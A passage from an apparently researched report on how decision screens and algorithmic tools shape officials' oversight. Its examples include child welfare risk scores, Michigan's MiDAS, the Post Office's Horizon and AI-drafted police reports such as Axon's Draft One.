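These staff could follow a score without trusting it, which also caused a problem later in the process. The caseworkers who investigate reports don't see the score, and some complained to a supervisor about reports she had screened in under pressure. She could not easily explain her decisions to them.

Kawakami and colleagues watched staff use the score in only 21 decisions, so they can't say how often anyone agreed with it against their own judgement. The earlier results may not apply to staff who have only worked with the score. The records from 2016 and 2017 cover the tool's first months, when many staff had worked without it, but four of the nine call screeners interviewed later had never done so. De-Arteaga and colleagues had asked whether such staff would catch errors as well as those with earlier experience, and neither study answers that question.

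### Scores that changed few decisions

In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) analysed word-for-word transcripts of caseworkers in Douglas County, Colorado, discussing cases while looking at a score. Caseworkers paid attention to very high and very low scores and disregarded those in the middle. When they disagreed with a score, they said that the algorithm gave too much weight to a family's past and took no account of context. They were unlikely to change a decision to match the score, but the researchers found no principled resistance to the tool.

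Transcripts record reasons as people give them, which makes them better evidence than interviews held weeks later. But they can't capture influence that goes unspoken. A caseworker who sees a score of 19 before the discussion starts may read the whole file with more suspicion and never mention the number.

*Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* (Haim and Vaithianathan, 2026) studies a similar tool in another large county in the western United States. A supervisor and up to three caseworkers meet for an hour and discuss up to four reports. From December 2021, the supervisor could open a dashboard that showed a score from 1 to 20, a risk category and a colour from green to red. For technical reasons, the dashboard worked only in morning sessions.

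Haim and Vaithianathan report that access to the score slightly reduced investigations of low-risk families. The effect faded over time even though supervisors consulted the tool more often, so an agency can't measure the tool's influence by how often staff open the dashboard.

These estimates are shaky. The abstract describes comparing the difference between morning and afternoon decisions before and after the tool arrived, but according to the limitations section, unreliable timestamps made this impossible. That leaves mainly a comparison between morning and afternoon teams, which handled somewhat different reports. After the tool arrived, morning teams screened in 48% of reports and afternoon teams 37%, although the average risk score was the same, so the raw gap is in the opposite direction to the reported effect. Vaithianathan also wrote the methodology report for the Douglas County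 tool, so she isn't a disinterested judge of such systems.

A separate analysis in the paper comes closer to isolating the effect of the display. The colour changes at fixed points on the model's scale, so two families with almost the same estimated risk can appear in different colours. Teams investigated more of the families just above the line between orange and red than those just below it, and sent more of them to the formal, more intrusive type of investigation. This fits the finding from Douglas County that extreme scores get the most attention. But most of the other colour changes had no detectable effect, and the change from "very low" to "low" risk coincided with fewer investigations. With four colour changes and two outcomes to test, one positive result could be due to chance. The category name also changes with the colour, so the analysis can't separate their effects.

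Haim and Vaithianathan suggest that agencies could investigate every high-risk report by default unless the team overrides this and gives reasons. This would be almost the same design as Allegheny's, but with the stated aim of making staff rely on the tool more. They argue that the score is better than the teams' own decisions at predicting which children the county will later remove from home. However, both county tools leave out relevant information. The one they studied is designed to exclude the current allegation, which is what the team has to judge.

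Greater reliance could also change which families face an investigation. In Allegheny, staff using the tool screened in 62% of reports involving Black children and 53% of the others. Fogliato and colleagues calculate that decisions based on the displayed score alone would have produced rates of 66% and 51%, a gap of 15 points instead of 9.

### Systems that officials seldom overrode

In Allegheny, staff overrode about a third of the mandatory labels. Published override rates for three European systems are far lower, but they cover all of each system's outputs, not only the most serious warnings.

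Polish job centres began using software in 2014 to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could get. Clerks could change the profile but did so in fewer than one case in a hundred, according to official figures publicised by the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital-rights group that published a report on the system in 2015. Explanations for the low rate included clerks' lack of time, fear of supervisors and belief that the software was objective. Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled against the legal basis for the profiling in 2018, and the government abolished the system in 2019.

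Spanish police use a system called VioGén when someone reports domestic violence. An officer fills in a questionnaire, and the software assigns a risk level that determines how much protection the victim gets. Officers can raise the level but not lower it. In an external audit published in 2022, the Eticas Foundation, a Spanish organisation that examines algorithms, reported that officers left the level unchanged in about 95% of cases. The successor system, VioGén 2, came into use in 2025 and dropped the lowest level, which had classed some women as facing no appreciable risk.

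RisCanvi estimates how likely prisoners in Catalonia are to reoffend, and prison staff use it when they consider leave or parole. Staff can change the result. In 2021, journalists reported that staff did so in about 3% of cases, according to figures from the Catalan justice department.

### What an override rate can't show

Rates this low may look like proof of over-reliance, but there are several other ways to produce them.

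The tool may agree with what staff would have done anyway. In Allegheny, before the tool existed, staff screened in 65% of the reports that would have qualified for the mandatory label. Afterwards they screened in 77%. The increase was 12 points, so the 77% figure alone could make the tool's influence look larger than it was.

The screen may also prevent some disagreements from being recorded. Suppose Spanish officers privately disagree with ten out of every hundred risk levels, and think five are too low and five too high. The screen lets them raise the first five but not lower the others, so the log shows 95% agreement even though the software didn't persuade the officers in five of those cases.

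Staff can also influence a score before it appears. Allegheny's call screeners learned to predict scores and used to "gamble on what this score's gonna be". Some calculated a score with and without a particular relative to see what difference it made. One person avoided applying allegation categories too liberally when they might raise the score unfairly. A decision-maker who adjusts the inputs until the score looks right doesn't need to override it, so the override rate can't show whether she is using good judgement or manipulating the score.

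Finally, staff may record agreement with a score because they fear the consequences of disagreeing. The Allegheny staff who worried about the monthly meetings disagreed with the score but recorded agreement anyway. The result for the family is the same as if staff had trusted the score too much, but the agency needs a different remedy, because training staff to be more sceptical won't help those who are already sceptical and afraid to show it.

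An agency that wanted to distinguish these explanations would need to keep more than a count of overrides:

- Errors among accepted cases. Independent reviewers could re-examine a random sample without seeing the score. Investigation results alone aren't enough, because the county learns much less about families it never investigates.
- A provisional decision recorded before the score appears, which would show whether the score changed anyone's mind.
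- Reasons for both answers. Allegheny asked only the staff who overrode the label, so it has no matching explanations from those who followed it.
- Changes to the inputs and repeated calculations, which would reveal disagreement that staff settled before the final score.
- Time spent on each case. A few seconds per case would be strong evidence that nobody read the file, although, as in the loan experiment, more time doesn't guarantee more care.

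### Why some staff resisted and others deferred

The settings differ most clearly in where the decision-maker's information came from. In Allegheny, the tool drew on databases while the call screener listened to the caller, so each had information the other lacked. In the three European systems, officials supplied much of the information themselves by filling in a questionnaire or an assessment, so they had less reason to be surprised by the result and often less independent evidence to challenge it with.

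Working conditions also differed. The American teams that discussed reports together had about 15 minutes for each one, while a Polish clerk who wanted to change a profile had to find the time and risk a supervisor's disapproval. Thea Snow's *From satisficing to artificing* (2021), based on interviews with frontline officials who used algorithmic tools, found that most combined the tool with their own judgement, some ignored it, and few deferred to it. Their use of a tool seemed to depend on whether they understood it, saw value in it and had a chance to modify it. All three depend on training and management as well as on the interface.

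Comparisons between countries can't separate these causes because tasks, laws and workloads also differ. Only comparisons within one agency come close to isolating the interface's effect. The Allegheny fault suggests that removing a label made little difference when staff could see the risk for themselves, and the colour analysis suggests that a red warning may have had a small effect of its own. Neither change was randomised, and neither study tested a preselected answer or batch approval.

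The effect of even a single screen feature can be hard to separate from the effect of management. An Allegheny supervisor knows that an analytics team will discuss the month's overrides, so her reluctance to fill in the text box may have little to do with the effort of typing. The software also creates part of the workload. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (Saxena and Guha, 2023), a two-year ethnography of a child welfare agency, found that caseworkers had to collect the data the algorithms needed and repair the disruption the tools caused, while short of time and under pressure from the organisation. It also describes a simple tool that led to better outcomes for families, but the agency had to invest heavily in the conditions for using it properly, so the tool's design can't fully explain those outcomes.

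## Government case records

Allegheny County let the researchers sit beside its staff. Few governments allow this, so most of what is publicly known about the screens officials use comes from lawsuits, inquiries, audits and freedom-of-information requests. These sources often describe a design and its consequences in detail, but they contain much less about how responsible the officials felt, since courts and auditors seldom have a reason to ask.

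Three of the five systems described here shaped how an official saw a case. In the other two, Michigan's unemployment system and the British Post Office's Horizon, the people affected had to use a screen themselves.

### Reasons for rejecting, none for accepting

The UK Home Office uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) to suggest which cases staff should look at next and what action to consider. IPIC applies fixed rules to immigration records and lists the results in order of priority. A member of staff then accepts or rejects each recommendation.

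In November 2024, The Guardian reported on training manuals that the Home Office had released to the campaign group Privacy International. According to the newspaper, staff who rejected a recommendation about returning someone to their home country had to tick boxes and write an explanation. Staff who agreed clicked "accept" and confirmed that they had updated other Home Office systems, but didn't have to explain their decision. As with the hypothetical benefits screen, rejecting a recommendation took more effort than accepting it.

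The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates data protection and freedom of information, ruled on a dispute over how much of the manuals the Home Office had to publish. The ICO's *Freedom of Information Act 2000 (FOIA) Decision notice* (2024) quotes the Home Office as saying that it encourages staff to reject unsuitable recommendations and sets no targets for accepting or rejecting them. Accepting a recommendation also doesn't trigger the action, because staff still have to enter it in the main casework system.

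If accepting a recommendation means extra data entry elsewhere, it could take longer overall than rejecting one, which complicates the claim that rejecting takes more effort. Nobody has published timings for either. However, data entry is routine, while a written reason for rejecting a recommendation gives a manager something to disagree with. The absence of targets is only partly reassuring, because Allegheny staff believed there was a limit on overrides, although nobody had announced one.

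The ICO accepted the Home Office's description after reading the manuals in full. But it was deciding whether the Home Office could keep parts of them secret, and did not examine how staff used the tool or whether the process complied with data protection law. The Home Office also told the requester that it checks a random sample of data from its rules every year, which could catch a faulty rule but not over-reliance by staff.

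The requester thought the manuals suggested that IPIC was used in substantive immigration applications. The Home Office replied that IPIC recommends which case to prioritise and never whether to grant an application or bail, and the ICO agreed. Even on the Home Office's account, the order of cases matters to the people involved, because enforcement staff will reach some of them first.

The migrants affected have little chance to object. The requester asked for the training materials in October 2023 and received redacted guides a year later, after the ICO had issued a formal notice requiring the Home Office to respond to its investigation. The Home Office withheld the factors that set the priorities, arguing that migrants could use them to make their own cases look unimportant. The requester answered that knowing a system's output is not enough to work out how it weighs the inputs. The ICO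 sided with the Home Office, so migrants cannot check whether a wrong entry has moved their case up the list.

In August 2025, Privacy International took its objections to the ICO in a data protection complaint, which also covers a tool for reviewing the electronic monitoring of migrants. *Complaint against the UK’s automated recommendation tools in immigration operations* alleges that "design nudges" and inconsistent guidance lead caseworkers to accept recommendations with little scrutiny, and argues that some decisions may in effect be fully automated. These are a campaign group's allegations, and Privacy International reports no outcome.

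There is no public count of how many wrong recommendations staff have accepted, and no evidence of how responsible they feel. No published document shows that the Home Office added the explanation to discourage rejections. The department may have wanted to learn which rules were producing bad recommendations, which would fit its claim that it encourages staff to reject them.

### A tool that stopped recommending release

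US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) began using its Risk Classification Assessment nationwide in about 2013. After an arrest, an officer enters details such as the person's criminal record and family ties. The software grades the person's danger to the public and risk of absconding, then recommends whether to detain them. A supervisor reviews the decision, and staff can depart from the recommendation.

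The tool could originally recommend release. Reuters reported in June 2018 that ICE had removed this option in 2017 to bring the tool into line with President Trump's orders on immigration enforcement. Officers could still release someone without the tool's recommendation.

The consequences became public in a federal lawsuit in New York, *Velesaca v. Decker*. The New York Civil Liberties Union obtained ICE's data and compared release rates for people the software had rated as low risk. ICE's New York office released about 47% of them between 2013 and June 2017, and about 3% from then until September 2019. The software was therefore still rating people as low risk after it had stopped recommending release for any of them.

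ICE denied having a policy of refusing release and said officers considered each case individually. In a preliminary ruling in May 2020, Judge Alvin Hellerstein found that the detainees were likely to prove that such a policy existed, and ordered the office to make individual decisions while the case continued.

The fall from 47% to 3% is far larger than any effect in the experiments on advice, but it can't be attributed to the screen alone. Officers who knew their managers wanted everyone detained would have detained people whatever the software recommended. To measure the screen's effect separately, ICE would have had to change the policy in some offices and the software in others.

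An officer who detained someone the tool had recommended releasing used to leave an override on file. After ICE removed the release recommendation, the same detention no longer conflicted with the tool. An auditor who counted overrides might have concluded that officers' decisions had begun to match the tool's recommendations.

ICE plainly made this change on purpose, whereas the motives behind IPIC are disputed. The change counts as a dark pattern if it steered officers who would otherwise have released people, but not if it merely matched the software to orders they already had. The lawsuit didn't settle that question, and it produced no measure of how responsible the officers felt. In 2015, the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general had called the earlier version of the tool "time consuming, resource intensive, and not effective" for deciding whom to release.

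### Visa applications in a spreadsheet

In 2018, Canada's immigration department built Chinook, a Microsoft Excel tool for processing applications to visit, study or work in the country temporarily. It copies information from the department's main case system into a spreadsheet, where an officer can see many applications in rows. The officer can add notes, record decisions and use a note generator that supplies standard wording for refusals.

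The department has repeatedly told critics that Chinook contains no artificial intelligence and doesn't recommend decisions. If so, officers have no advice from it to over-rely on, but they could still rely too heavily on an applicant's row in the spreadsheet. A student's letter explaining why she chose a Canadian college may be in the main system, but an officer has to leave the spreadsheet to read it.

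Standard wording creates a different risk. Officers often refuse an application because they are "not satisfied" that the applicant will leave Canada at the end of the stay. An officer can enter that sentence after reading the application carefully or just to finish a row quickly. Ready-made wording also makes refusing easier, although how much this favors refusal depends on how much an officer has to write when approving an application.

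The UK's Department for Work and Pensions has published a prototype with a similar feature on its public code repository. The prototype helps staff respond to appeals against decisions about capacity for work. If a claimant mentions medication, the official can open a sample reply stating that taking medication doesn't necessarily make a person incapable of work. For one ground of appeal, a single click pastes into the response a sample answer that rejects the claimant's argument. The official can edit or ignore the text, but the design provides a finished argument for one side before the official has written anything. A prototype isn't evidence of what staff use in live cases.

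Critics of Chinook have focused on missing records. In *Ocran v. Canada* (2022), a study-permit case, a department official described the tool in a sworn statement. Officers' working notes in the spreadsheet were not kept. The department maintained that the official record is the main system, which holds the decision and the reasons. The Federal Court did not consider the loss of the spreadsheet enough in itself to overturn a refusal.

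The court took a similar approach in *Haghshenas v. Canada* (2023). An Iranian applicant who wanted a work permit to start a business argued that software had decided his case. The judge ruled against him, finding that a visa officer had made the decision. The judge held that the court had to judge whether that decision was reasonable on the record, regardless of what had helped assemble the material.

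This is a defensible way to review a decision, since a judge can overturn a badly reasoned refusal whether or not Chinook was involved. But it gives little protection against a badly designed process. Two officers could send out the same paragraph, one after reading the whole file and the other after glancing at a spreadsheet row. If the paragraph fits the evidence, a judge can't tell which officer read the file. The working notes might have helped, as might a log of which documents the officer opened.

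Refused applicants can lose a college place or a job offer, but nobody has established how many would have been approved without Chinook. Lawyers linked the tool to rising refusals of students, but the pandemic and changes in applications and policy could also explain a rise, so national refusal rates can't show whether Chinook caused it. The department says it built Chinook for efficiency, and the court cases revealed no plan to increase refusals. The courts didn't examine whether officers who work through a spreadsheet feel less responsible for each applicant.

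### When silence became fraud

Michigan's unemployment agency introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) in October 2013. The system compared claimants' reports with employers' records and looked for signs of fraud. For many claims, it also issued the fraud finding itself, so no official saw a recommendation they could reject.

One source of false suspicion was a method called income spreading. Employers reported wages by quarter, while claimants reported them by week. Suppose a woman earned $6,500 in the first six weeks of a quarter, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other seven. Spreading the $6,500 evenly over 13 weeks gives her $500 a week. She then appears to have hidden wages in every week of her claim, although she reported everything correctly.

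MiDAS sent claimants suspected of fraud a questionnaire. One question was whether they had intentionally provided false information to get benefits they were not entitled to. Another was why they had believed they were entitled to benefits, which is hard to answer for someone who was in fact entitled. Claimants had about ten days to respond. The questionnaire often went to an online account that people had stopped checking once their benefits ended, sometimes years earlier. The system could treat a missing reply as grounds for a fraud finding.

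The US Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit described this process in *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019), but at that early stage of the case it had to assume that the claimants' account was true. There is less doubt about the results, because they appear in the state's own figures. In 2017 the agency published a review of fraud findings made between October 2013 and August 2015.

| How the agency reached the finding | Findings reviewed | Share wrong |
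|---|---|---|
| By computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| With some staff involvement | 22,589 | 44% |

That comes to roughly 44,000 wrong findings. The often-quoted error rate of 93% comes from an earlier stage of the same review, when the agency had checked 22,427 fully automated findings. Neither figure comes from an independent audit, but an agency has little reason to exaggerate its own mistakes. Both rates measure wrong accusations of fraud, and some of these claimants may still have received money they weren't owed through an honest mistake.

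The second row is more relevant to human oversight. An error rate of 44% is very poor for a process that included people. If Michigan had reported only that staff took part in these findings, it would have given a quite misleading impression of the quality of those findings. The row doesn't show that staff halved the error rate, because the agency didn't assign them cases at random, and "some involvement" could mean anything from a full review to a small administrative step.

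The penalty for fraud could be four times the sum in dispute, so a supposed overpayment of $3,000 could become a debt of $15,000 before interest. The state collected these debts from wages and tax refunds. Many claimants missed the 30-day deadline to appeal because the notice had gone to the same neglected account, and they learned of the accusation only when the state began to collect.

The agency stopped issuing fully automated fraud findings in 2015 and later refunded about $21 million. It continued to fight a class action, *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency*, partly by arguing that the claimants had sued too late. In July 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court held that they could seek damages from the state for violating their constitutional rights. That October the state agreed to pay $20 million.

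The state collected money from fraud penalties, so it had a financial interest in the findings. That interest is consistent with a deliberate trap, but also with managers who trusted a new system and didn't check it. No document in the published record shows which explanation is correct. The record also can't show whether officials felt less responsible when they confirmed a finding, and in the fully automated cases no official reviewed the individual claim.

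### A shortfall that branches had to accept

Around 2000, the Post Office introduced Horizon, an accounting system made by Fujitsu. Self-employed operators ran most branches under contract. Every four or five weeks, an operator counted the branch's cash and stock, and Horizon reported a shortfall if the count was lower than its own figures.

In the Common Issues judgment of March 2019, the first major ruling in *Bates v Post Office*, Mr Justice Fraser examined what branch operators could do when Horizon showed a shortfall. They could make up the difference with their own money or, for larger sums, choose "settle centrally", which moved the amount to an account that the Post Office could collect from. Until they did one or the other, the branch could not roll over into the next trading period and continue business as normal. The screen had no option to dispute the shortfall, so anyone who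 disagreed had to accept the figure in Horizon and then telephone a helpline.

In an earlier version of Horizon, operators could place an unexplained discrepancy in a local suspense account while they looked for the cause. The Post Office removed this option in 2005, as part of a programme that changed branch accounting and debt recovery. The public inquiry into the scandal heard that managers thought some operators used the account to hide losses. Some may have done so, but the change also removed the option for operators whose losses existed only in Horizon.

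Pamela Stubbs, one of the six lead claimants in the 2019 trial, ran a branch in Berkshire and began to see unexplained shortfalls after the branch moved into a temporary building. She reported them and asked for help finding the cause, but the Post Office pressed her to pay. Jo Hamilton, who ran a village branch in Hampshire, watched one shortfall double while she followed the helpline's instructions. The Post Office charged her with theft, although its investigator had found no evidence that she had stolen anything. She pleaded guilty to false accounting after prosecutors agreed to drop the theft charge, and the Court of Appeal quashed her conviction in 2021.

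The Post Office argued at the 2019 trial that operators could dispute a figure through the helpline, and that the trading statement they signed was comparable to a settled account. Fraser rejected the comparison for operators who had reported a dispute. He also held that the standard older contract made operators liable only for losses caused by their negligence, carelessness or error, not for every shortfall Horizon displayed. In a second judgment that December, he found that bugs in Horizon could create shortfalls and had done so.

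Sir Wyn Williams, who chairs the inquiry, published the first volume of its final report, covering the harm to people and their compensation, in July 2025. He put the number of people convicted at about 1,000 and found that at least 13 people may have killed themselves because of the scandal. He also concluded that some Post Office employees, including senior ones, knew or should have known that the earlier version of Horizon could make errors, while the organisation kept presenting Horizon's data as reliable.

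The evidence of intent is therefore mixed. Somebody decided to remove the suspense account, and the organisation kept denying faults that some of its staff knew or should have known about. That doesn't show that the accounting screen's designers expected it to collect false debts. They may have assumed that nearly every shortfall was real, and so thought a button for disputing one would encourage people to delay payment.

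Horizon is also the only one of these five cases with direct statements from officials about how they saw their own part. Stephen Bradshaw, a Post Office investigator, told the inquiry in January 2024 that he was not technically minded and would have expected people above him to pass on any problem with the system. This resembles what Bandura called shifting responsibility to an authority. But Bradshaw was speaking years later, at a public inquiry where he had good reason to play down his role, so his evidence can't show what he felt while investigating operators.

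### The five systems by feature

| System | Relevant design | What became harder | Evidence about intent |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPIC | Reportedly required reasons only for a rejection | Rejecting a recommendation | None published |
| Risk Classification Assessment | Could no longer recommend release | Releasing someone with the tool's support | ICE removed the result to fit its policy |
| Chinook | Rows of applications and standard refusal wording | Reconstructing how an officer decided | The department cites efficiency |
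| MiDAS | Could treat a missing reply as grounds for a fraud finding | Contesting an accusation in time | A financial interest, but no documented plan |
| Horizon | No option to dispute a shortfall | Trading without accepting a debt | Deliberate removal of the suspense account |

IPIC is the clearest example of effort asymmetry for officials, but it has the least evidence of harm. The best-documented harm comes from Horizon and MiDAS, which limited what the affected people themselves could do. Those two cases became well known because thousands of people lost money and some of them sued. A text box that discouraged officials from helping a few hundred migrants might never be noticed, so the difference in evidence doesn't show that removing an option is always worse than making it tedious.

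The cases also differ in what better oversight by officials could have achieved. A Home Office caseworker can reject a bad recommendation but has to write an explanation. An ICE officer could release someone, but only by going against the software's recommendation and, in the judge's preliminary view, the office's policy. The fully automated Michigan cases involved no official who could have been retrained. Like the one-way risk levels in the Spanish police system, these designs restrict what people can do before automation bias can affect their decisions.

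### How blocked objections become agreement

When a branch operator gave in and settled a shortfall she thought was false, Horizon recorded the settlement but had no field for her belief that the figure was wrong. If she called the helpline, any note of the call was in a different system. A debt collector who opened the account months later saw a sum that the operator had apparently agreed to pay.

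That apparent agreement was very weak evidence. Suppose operators who could choose freely would accept 90% of real shortfalls and 20% of false ones. Acceptance would then be four and a half times as likely when money was really missing, so an official could reasonably give it some weight. But if the branch can't trade until the operator accepts, nearly everyone accepts, whether or not the shortfall is real. The entry in the account looks the same as one accepted freely, but it can't help distinguish a real loss from a software fault.

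Operators had to sign a declaration that their trading statements were accurate, and that signature could also be used against them in court. If an operator couldn't afford to cover a shortfall and declared that all the cash was there so she could open the next morning, she had made a false statement. The Post Office could prosecute her for it even if the shortfall was only an error in Horizon.

Michigan treated a claimant's silence as acceptance. The record looked the same whether the claimant had ignored a questionnaire or never seen it. An official who checked the file later would find an accusation, no reply and no appeal, as a guilty person's file might also show. To tell these cases apart, the agency would have needed to know at least whether the claimant had opened the message.

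Officials' doubts can be lost in a similar way. After 2017, an ICE officer who would have followed a recommendation to release no longer received one, and doubts that a Canadian officer noted in a spreadsheet were lost with the working notes. With IPIC, the gap in the record arises earlier, because migrants can hardly complain about the tool's recommendation when they don't know what it is.

These gaps also mislead managers. If an organisation counts disputes to judge whether its system works, a screen that prevents disputes will make the system look accurate. Managers may then see no need to investigate faults or staff a helpline properly, and the next person who complains will seem unusual. Operators who used Horizon were often told that nobody else was having problems. The organisation can also point to the operator's acceptance of the debt when critics ask who was responsible. This is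 close to the agency laundering that Rubel and colleagues describe, except that the Post Office used the operator's forced agreement as well as the software to deflect responsibility.

This gives an official a plausible reason to feel less responsible, because collecting a debt that someone has accepted seems less serious than taking money from someone who says it isn't owed. None of the five cases includes a comparison that would test this, such as officials reviewing the same shortfall with and without a recorded objection. The design was not technically necessary, since the Post Office added an option to Horizon after the 2019 judgments that let operators ask for a review of a discrepancy or dispute it.

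## Officials who sign documents drafted by AI

Some officials now sign whole documents drafted by software. The software turns a recording or transcript into a police report, case note or summary, which an official edits and files as part of the record. A branch operator who settled a false shortfall in Horizon similarly put her name to a figure that a computer had produced.

A risk score gives the official one claim to accept or reject, but a drafted report may contain forty statements about who was present, what they said and what happened next. Suppose each statement has a 99% chance of being right and errors occur independently. The whole draft then has a 0.99⁴⁰, or about 67%, chance of being right, so about a third of such reports would contain at least one mistake. The official has to find any mistakes and also notice anything the draft leaves out.

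The agency also can't count overrides as it usually would, and the number of edits is a poor substitute because an official can correct many punctuation errors and still leave in a false accusation. AI-generated text is harder to recognise as automated than Chinook's standard refusal wording, because it reads as if somebody wrote it about that case.

### How Draft One works

Draft One writes police reports from the audio of officers' body cameras. Its maker, Axon, also sells the cameras. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital-rights group, studied user manuals, police emails and procurement records to work out how officers use Draft One, and published its findings in July 2025.

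Draft One uses a variant of ChatGPT to write a narrative from the recorded speech but not the video. The draft has bracketed gaps where officers should add details missing from the audio, but they can delete the brackets without filling them in. Officers then correct the text and sign a statement that they used Draft One and that the report matches their recollection. They paste the text into their report, and the draft disappears when they close the window.

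Drafting reports from audio alone introduces errors. EFF points out that someone who keeps saying "yeah" to show they are listening could appear to be agreeing or confessing. Sims recounts in *That time when an AI police report hallucinated an officer* that a draft in Heber City, Utah, described an officer turning into a frog because a Disney film was playing in the background. Fradella and White (2026), in *AI is writing police reports, but studies find it doesn't save time*, describe a more worrying error from an Australian test on a past case. According to the draft, a person with a hidden firearm had previously threatened a woman's life, but on the footage she had said there were no threats.

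Officers caught both errors. Anyone who read the first draft would have noticed the frog, but the invented threat sounds like an ordinary line in a police report, so only someone who remembered the conversation or replayed the footage could tell it was false.

In a University of South Carolina study, AI-assisted police reports used more advanced vocabulary but received significantly lower ratings for accuracy than reports officers wrote themselves, according to *Michigan officers turn to AI for police reports*, a September 2026 investigation by the Detroit television station WXYZ. But the undersheriff of Kent County, Michigan, which limits the tool to non-violent offences, told WXYZ that prosecutors liked the AI reports and found them typically more thorough than some of those his officers typed.

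### Planted errors

Axon offers police departments an optional safeguard against officers who sign drafts without reading them. The software inserts deliberate mistakes that officers have to find and remove. In a demonstration by police in Warren, Michigan, the draft contained a claim that the main suspect had "a convincing alibi involving a time loop" and a handful of other planted errors. Some officers call these errors "Easter eggs".

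Warren used the feature during its trial of Draft One, but there is no public count of the departments that have turned it on. The prosecutor's office in Macomb County, which includes Warren, lists such tests among the safeguards it discusses with police, so it apparently doesn't assume that every department has them.

Planted errors should catch an officer who pastes in a draft unread, but they are a much weaker test of whether the officer has checked the facts. A time loop stands out to someone skimming the page, and an officer who knows there are only a few planted errors can stop after finding them. An error like the invented threat in Australia would be a better test, but an officer who missed it could put a false allegation into evidence. To prevent this, the software would have to keep a list of its planted errors and block the report until the officer had removed them all. Axon told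 police in Frederick, Colorado, that a bug had let officers get around even the existing guardrails against unread reports at least three times.

Warren also requires officers to write at least 10% of each narrative, but an officer could meet that threshold by adding details such as the weather, without changing any doubtful sentences. Axon says in its *Detailed Description of Use Case* that it is developing a way for Draft One to learn each agency's preferred style from officers' routine edits, so that future drafts need fewer of them. This would spare officers some tedious work, but it might also remove one of their reasons for going through the text sentence by sentence.

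Police1's *AI can write the police report. But who defends it in court?* reports that Eric Atstupenas, a lawyer for the Massachusetts police chiefs' association, told a police conference in October 2026 that officers may check the first few drafts carefully but, after dozens that seem accurate, stop reading closely enough to catch an invented fact. This is a prediction, though it fits what Cummings expected of hospital staff after a long run of good recommendations. Police departments could test it by planting errors in drafts and comparing how often officers miss them in their first and twelfth months of using AI drafts.

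### Why the first draft matters

An Axon product manager said at a public discussion that the company doesn't store the original draft, "and that's by design", because it did not want to "create more disclosure headaches for our customers and our attorney's offices". Such direct statements of intent are rare in the study of interface design. The statement is about what lawyers can later demand to see, and it doesn't show that Axon wants officers to accept errors. But not storing the draft also removes the best evidence of whether officers accept them.

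Suppose an auditor compares 100 signed reports with the footage and finds 15 factual errors. If the software's first drafts still exist, she might discover that they contained 40 errors, and that officers corrected 30, missed 10, and added 5 of their own. The officers let through 25% of the software's errors. Without the drafts, she could not distinguish this case from one in which the drafts contained 12 errors, officers missed all of them, and officers added 3. In that second case, the officers would have over-relied on the software every time it was wrong.

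Another Axon representative defended the policy by saying nobody expects police to keep every version of a report written in a word processor. EFF replies that a word-processor draft has one author, whereas a Draft One report combines text from Axon and the officer. EFF has the better argument, because the practical question is what the officer did with text the officer didn't write.

Agencies' logs record that an officer requested a draft and signed the acknowledgement, but not what the officer changed. Police in Lafayette, Indiana, told EFF that they couldn't list their Draft One reports. The Palm Beach County sheriff's office in Florida, which requires a disclosure in every report, found more than 3,000 by searching for the words "draft one". Axon could already identify such reports itself, and it exported the data for the Frederick police after a journalist asked for it.

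Section 13663 of the California Penal Code, in force since January 2026, requires police to keep the first draft of a report written with AI. The report must name every AI program used, state that AI wrote it "either fully or in part", and carry the officer's signature. The Los Angeles County Sheriff's Department's *Law Enforcement use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, which applies the law locally, directs staff to keep the first AI draft for as long as the official report. While the bill was before the legislature, EFF wrote that Draft One, as then designed, could not comply with it. EFF reports that Utah passed a law requiring a disclaimer and a certification by the officer.

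A saved draft lets an auditor see which sentences the officer changed, but not whether the officer read the others, because a careful officer would also leave a correct sentence alone. To find out how well officers check drafts, the auditor also has to compare the drafts with the footage and see whether officers corrected the sentences that were wrong.

### What a signature proves

An officer who signs a Draft One report declares that it accurately describes their recollection. The signature makes the officer answerable for the report, and a defence lawyer can question them about every line. But the signature is weak evidence of how carefully the officer checked the draft, because it is the same whether the review took ten seconds or two hours.

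The draft may also affect what the officer remembers. The American Civil Liberties Union argues that officers should record what they remember before they see an AI account that could contaminate their memory, according to Engadget's *ACLU highlights the rise of AI-generated police reports*. Mosier's finding that pilots "remembered" expected cues that had never appeared gives some support to this worry. An officer could sign in good faith without realizing that a memory came from the draft.

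Concerns about authorship affected two Arizona court cases in November 2026. In one, a state trooper had arrested a man for drink-driving after reportedly seeing him drive at over 100 miles per hour. The trooper's statement ended with a disclosure that Truleo, another AI tool, had helped to generate it. According to ABC15's *Court releases DUI suspect after AI-generated police report*, court commissioner Daniel Fenzel said he could not "meaningfully weigh" whether AI had written the allegations. He therefore could not find probable cause, the minimum grounds for holding someone, and released the man. Prosecutors later charged him.

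According to Pereira and Watts in *AI in arrest report prompts judge to release DUI suspect*, the trooper's agency responded that each trooper remains the report's author and must check the draft against the footage. The commissioner had no record of whether the trooper had followed this rule.

In the other case, police in Gilbert had used Draft One. Fenzel found probable cause for two minor charges but gave the evidence limited weight because he didn't know how much the software had contributed. He rejected a more serious assault charge because the report didn't show that the alleged victim had reason to fear immediate injury, which was unrelated to his concern about the software. According to ABC15's *MCAO warns law enforcement about AI use in police narratives*, Gilbert police said they knew of no other commissioner in the county who had raised such concerns, so the rulings may reflect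 one man's approach.

Two days before the Gilbert arrest, county prosecutors sent police a draft of a longer disclosure and admitted that they didn't know exactly what judges wanted. Officers who sign it state that AI served "solely as an administrative writing aid" and that they provided all the facts. An officer who started from a Draft One narrative would have trouble signing that truthfully, because the software had already selected which facts to take from the recording. The rulings may also discourage honesty, since the disclosure led to the release of the trooper's suspect, and an agency that said nothing about AI might have avoided the problem. Saved drafts would give courts something more reliable than an officer's disclosure or the lack of one.

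### Case notes in social work

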